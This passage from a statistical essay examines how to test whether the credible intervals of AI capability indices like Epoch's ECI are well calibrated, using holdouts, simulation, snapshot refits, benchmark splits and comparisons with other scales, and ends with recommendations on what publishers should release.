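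This test takes a fair number of scores. A tenth of the table that Ho and colleagues used is only 132 scores, and even perfectly accurate intervals could easily contain anywhere from 85% to 95% of them. Answers to individual questions are more plentiful, and *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) checks its credible intervals for AI models' abilities against held-out answers.

The four-capability model, which covers people as well as AI models, gives a predicted range for each score in its table. Too many scores fell near the middle of their ranges, so the model's developers concluded that the intervals were wider than the data required.

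That is less reassuring than it sounds, unless they hid each score before predicting it, which they don't describe doing. A model always does better on the scores it was fitted to than on new ones. Suppose a model estimates one capability from six equally informative scores, and its 90% intervals contain exactly 90% of new scores. Those intervals will contain about 95% of the six scores it was fitted to. If it freely estimates four capabilities from six scores, the intervals will contain nearly all of the scores it was fitted to. The four-capability model's priors limit this effect, but the bulge in the middle may be weak evidence of how the model would do on new scores. Fariss and colleagues' check of their GDP estimates had the same weakness.

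Even a proper test on hidden scores can easily miss capability intervals that are too narrow. Suppose the fit gives a model's capability a standard deviation of one point when the typical error is two. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.13, one point of capability changes a score near 50% by about 3.25 percentage points, while noise has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| What the "90%" interval is for | How often it contains the real value |
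|---|---|
| The model's true capability | 59% |
| One hidden score | 85% |
| The average of ten hidden scores | 70% |

(The last row assumes ten similar benchmarks with independent noise.)

Noise in a single hidden score masks most of the error in the model's estimated capability. Averaging ten hidden scores removes much of that noise but leaves the capability error. This makes the average a better test of the intervals, but only heavily tested models have enough scores to hide ten.

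### Hiding a benchmark or a developer

Hiding scores at random is also too easy a test because it leaves closely related scores in the table. If an analyst hides one Claude model's score on a software benchmark, the model's scores on other software benchmarks are still there. Predicting scores is harder when the analyst removes a whole group, such as one developer's models or one benchmark's scores. To test a developer's models, the analyst can estimate the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes without them, then estimate each model's capability from half of its scores and predict the other half. To test a benchmark, the analyst has to keep five or ten of its scores, since the equation can't predict anything on a benchmark of unknown difficulty.

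A run of misses in the same direction is a sign that the intervals are too narrow. Ho and colleagues found some in their own fit. On SWE-bench Verified, the expected score was too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their expected scores and several Claude models fell short. The equation explained 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, but that figure measures how close the central predictions were, not whether the intervals were wide enough.

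A test that checks scores one at a time can miss correlated errors entirely. Suppose ten software benchmarks each have noise of 10 percentage points, and a model's errors on any two of them have a correlation of 0.3. Each score will fall inside its 90% interval 90% of the time. But if the analyst treats the errors as independent, the 90% interval for the average of the ten scores will contain the actual average only 61% of the time.

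*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) held out AI models rather than scores. It refitted an item response model on 80% of the models, then compared each remaining model's accuracy on a subset of questions with its accuracy on the full benchmark. This is still an easier test than holding out all of a developer's models if the 80% includes models from the same families as the held-out ones.

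### Simulating models with known capabilities

Simulation is the only test that compares the intervals with true capabilities, because the analyst sets those capabilities. The analyst picks a capability for each AI model and a difficulty, slope and noise level for each benchmark, then generates scores for the same model-benchmark pairs that have scores in the real data. The analyst then fits the statistical model to the generated scores, counts how many of the 90% intervals contain the chosen capabilities, and repeats the process a few hundred times.

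If the simulated scores follow the statistical model's assumptions and the intervals are still too narrow, the problem is in the fitting method. The bootstrap that Epoch used until November 2026 would probably have produced intervals that were too narrow for AI models with few benchmark scores. The table shows a simplified case in which each score implies a capability with an independent, normally distributed error, and the estimate is the average of those implied capabilities.

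| Scores for the model | How often a 90% bootstrap interval contains the true value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 75% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 20 | 87% |

(Each interval extends 1.645 bootstrap standard deviations either side of the average.)

Four was also the minimum number of scores for inclusion in the index.

A Bayesian fit should pass when the simulation draws everything from the fit's own priors and likelihood, so a pass mainly shows that the code works. A more useful test breaks those assumptions on purpose, by inflating one developer's scores, deleting the worst results, or generating scores from a different curve. For example, suppose a model's estimate has a standard deviation of two points. If contamination raises the estimate by two points, its 90% interval will contain the truth only 74% of the time, and if contamination raises it by four points, only 36% of the time. The simulation shows how much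 a given amount of inflation lowers coverage, but it can't show how large the real inflation is.

Epoch AI's methodology page lists convergence checks for the current index and no coverage test of this kind.

### Fitting an old snapshot

An analyst can also fit the table as it stood on, say, 1 January 2026 and predict the scores that the same models received later. This is closer to how people use the index than hiding scores at random, because the later scores come from newer benchmarks and different testers. It can also expose contamination, because contaminated models should do worse than the old fit predicts on benchmarks written after their release.

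The capability estimates themselves provide a check that doesn't require knowing the truth. New scores should move an estimate, but only by a predictable amount:

typical change = √(old standard deviation² − new standard deviation²)

If new scores cut the standard deviation of a model's estimate from 2.0 to 1.5 points, the estimate should typically move by 1.3 points, and about 90% of such changes should be smaller than 2.2 points. If estimates routinely move by four or five points, the old intervals were too narrow. Economists could run the same test on successive editions of a national-income database.

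Both fits have to use the same method and the same reference models. GPT-6 Astra's rise from 166 to 169 can't be used for this test because Epoch changed its method between the two fits.

### Changing the benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) divides its AI models into two halves and fits each half separately, to check whether both give similar estimates for its test questions. The benchmarks in a capability index can be split in the same way, so that each model gets one estimate from each half. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about 90% of the differences between the two should be under 5.8 points.

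A random split of the benchmarks mostly tests whether the fit estimates the noise correctly. Splitting them by subject, by age or by who ran them tests whether the choice of benchmarks affects the results more than the intervals allow for. No split will reveal an error that both halves share, such as one caused by training aimed at benchmarks in general. When Epoch AI launched the index, it said it planned to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks, which would allow anyone to run these tests.

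Gringras and Salahshoor's *Frontier Lag* audit measured how far the models in academic papers trailed the best model available. They repeated it, replacing the whole index with each of two other scales: Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| | ECI | Arena Elo | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
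| Papers the scale could cover | 12,668 | 11,836 | 10,192 |
| Median gap behind the best model | 10.45 | 94.43 | Positive |
| Yearly growth of the gap | 4.07 | 28.8 | Positive |
| Median gap behind a stronger sibling | 12.63 | 111.89 | 0 |

The main conclusions held on all three scales. The typical paper tested a model behind the frontier, and the gap was growing. The growth rate is less certain, at 39% of the median gap per year on the ECI and 30% on Arena Elo, although the two scales cover somewhat different papers.

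The last row compares each paper's model with a better one from the same family, released within 90 days of it. On the ECI this gap has to be positive, because the audit defined "better" by the ECI. On the Artificial Analysis index the median gap is zero, for reasons that Gringras and Salahshoor couldn't identify. The comparison was also fragile, because 2,588 of its 4,014 papers involved a single pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the data were exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day, to OpenAI's own release date, cut the ECI gap from 12.63 to 8.54.

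Gringras and Salahshoor also planned to reweight the ECI's own benchmarks, for example by using only coding and maths, but they don't report the results. Reweighting would have tested the choice of benchmarks more directly.

### Checking Zhu's scale against other measures

Zhu compared a capability scale with several outside measures.

| Compared with | Models in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
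| ECI | 504 | 0.930 |
| Release date | 757 | 0.880 |
| Arena preference rank | 69 | −0.700 |

(The last figure is negative because the best model in the Arena has rank 1, so higher capability should go with a lower number.)

The close agreement with the ECI is weak evidence that either scale is accurate. Zhu took the benchmark scores from Epoch's own database, and both scales fit an S-shaped curve with one capability per model, so any error in the scores affects both. Suppose true capability has a standard deviation of 1, the shared data add an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each method adds a separate error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two scales will then have a correlation of 0.99 with each other but only 0.89 with true capability. Models from 2023 to 2026 also differ so much that almost any sensible measure will rank them similarly, as Zhu acknowledges.

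The Arena comparison is more independent because it relies on people's votes instead of benchmark scores. However, people may prefer an answer for its style, so even a perfect capability scale wouldn't match their votes exactly. Gringras and Salahshoor found a closer match between the Arena and the ECI, with a rank correlation of 0.918 across 53 models. Correlations are lower among models of similar ability, so the two samples may differ mainly in how wide a range of ability they cover.

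Zhu also fitted separate item response models to the answers on individual questions from five benchmarks. The table shows how well the resulting ability estimates, and plain accuracy on the same questions, matched the overall scale.

| Benchmark | Models | Usable questions | Correlation of question-level ability | Correlation of plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 78 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
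| SimpleQA Verified (factual questions) | 13 | 887 | 0.731 | 0.665 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30 | 358 | 0.728 | 0.799 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 10 | 11 | 0.564 | 0.807 |
| Chess puzzles | 20 | 79 | 0.098 | 0.210 |

The median correlation is 0.728. This is a stricter check than the one against the ECI, although the five benchmarks contribute to Zhu's scale, which should raise the correlations. The samples are tiny. With ten models, a correlation of 0.806 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.95, and the chess correlation could plausibly be between −0.36 and 0.52. The models tested on chess also covered a narrow range of ability. Still, plain accuracy on the chess puzzles barely followed the scale either, so the question-level fit probably didn't cause the low correlation. General capability may be a poor predictor of chess performance.

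None of these correlations tests the width of an interval. Making every interval ten times wider would leave all of them unchanged.

Zhu's standard errors are smallest at the frontier, where models have the most scores. The median error was 0.197 for 2024 releases and 0.097 for 2026 releases. Zhu could explain 13% of the variation in these errors before accounting for the number of scores per model, and 69% after.

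Those small errors come partly from the equation, though. Zhu's fit assumes the same noise in logits at every level of capability, so saturation can't make an estimate less certain. The question-level fits don't make that assumption, and they suggest that saturation should make estimates less certain. On all five benchmarks, the questions were most informative about models below the top tenth of those tested. Zhu's errors for the newest models are therefore probably too small. In Epoch AI's bootstrap results, the pattern was reversed for at least some leading models. The interval was 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.5 points wide for Claude Fable 5, though part of that difference comes from Claude Fable 5's distance from the two reference models.

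### What to publish

Outsiders can run most of these tests only if the publisher releases enough material to repeat the fit. The most important item is a frozen copy of the score table behind each release. Gringras and Salahshoor deposited the April 2026 ECI data they used, along with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Links to the original web pages are a poor substitute. Zhu recovered only about 57% of the records in a single attempt to download the archived price pages again.

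The code should be published with the data. Ho and colleagues published their code, and one command recomputes every number in Zhu's paper from the saved files.

A publisher with a Bayesian fit should also release the joint draws. For the current ECI, these are 4,000 values for each of 264 capabilities and for the difficulty, slope and noise level of each of 59 benchmarks, or about 1.8 million numbers in some 14 megabytes. Readers could use them to make the comparisons and frontier estimates that separate intervals don't allow, or to predict a new score and check the prediction against the actual result.

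Readers also need to see results under other reasonable choices of curve, noise and benchmarks. Some of Epoch's choices have good support. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* rejected equal slopes on all eight of its benchmarks. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, letting slopes vary between questions improved the fit in all 11 languages of a maths test, while adding a guessing rate made little further difference. Both papers compared questions within a benchmark, so they support varying slopes in general more than they support Epoch's particular curve for whole benchmarks. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, provides software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting and formally comparing Bayesian models of this general kind, including on evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

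Finally, the publisher should keep a log of revisions to the index that records whether each value changed because of new scores, corrected scores or a new method. Epoch AI has a dated changelog for the documentation of its models database. Zhu's paper shows why a log is useful. Its first version reported that AI prices at constant capability fell by 0.73 a year in logs. Zhu then realised that the last month's prices came from a different source and that the switch had produced much of the apparent fall. Among the 203 models with prices in both of the last two months, the median price change was zero. The revised version drops the last month, reports a fall of 0.51 and explains the change in a note, so anyone who cited the first figure can see what was wrong with it.
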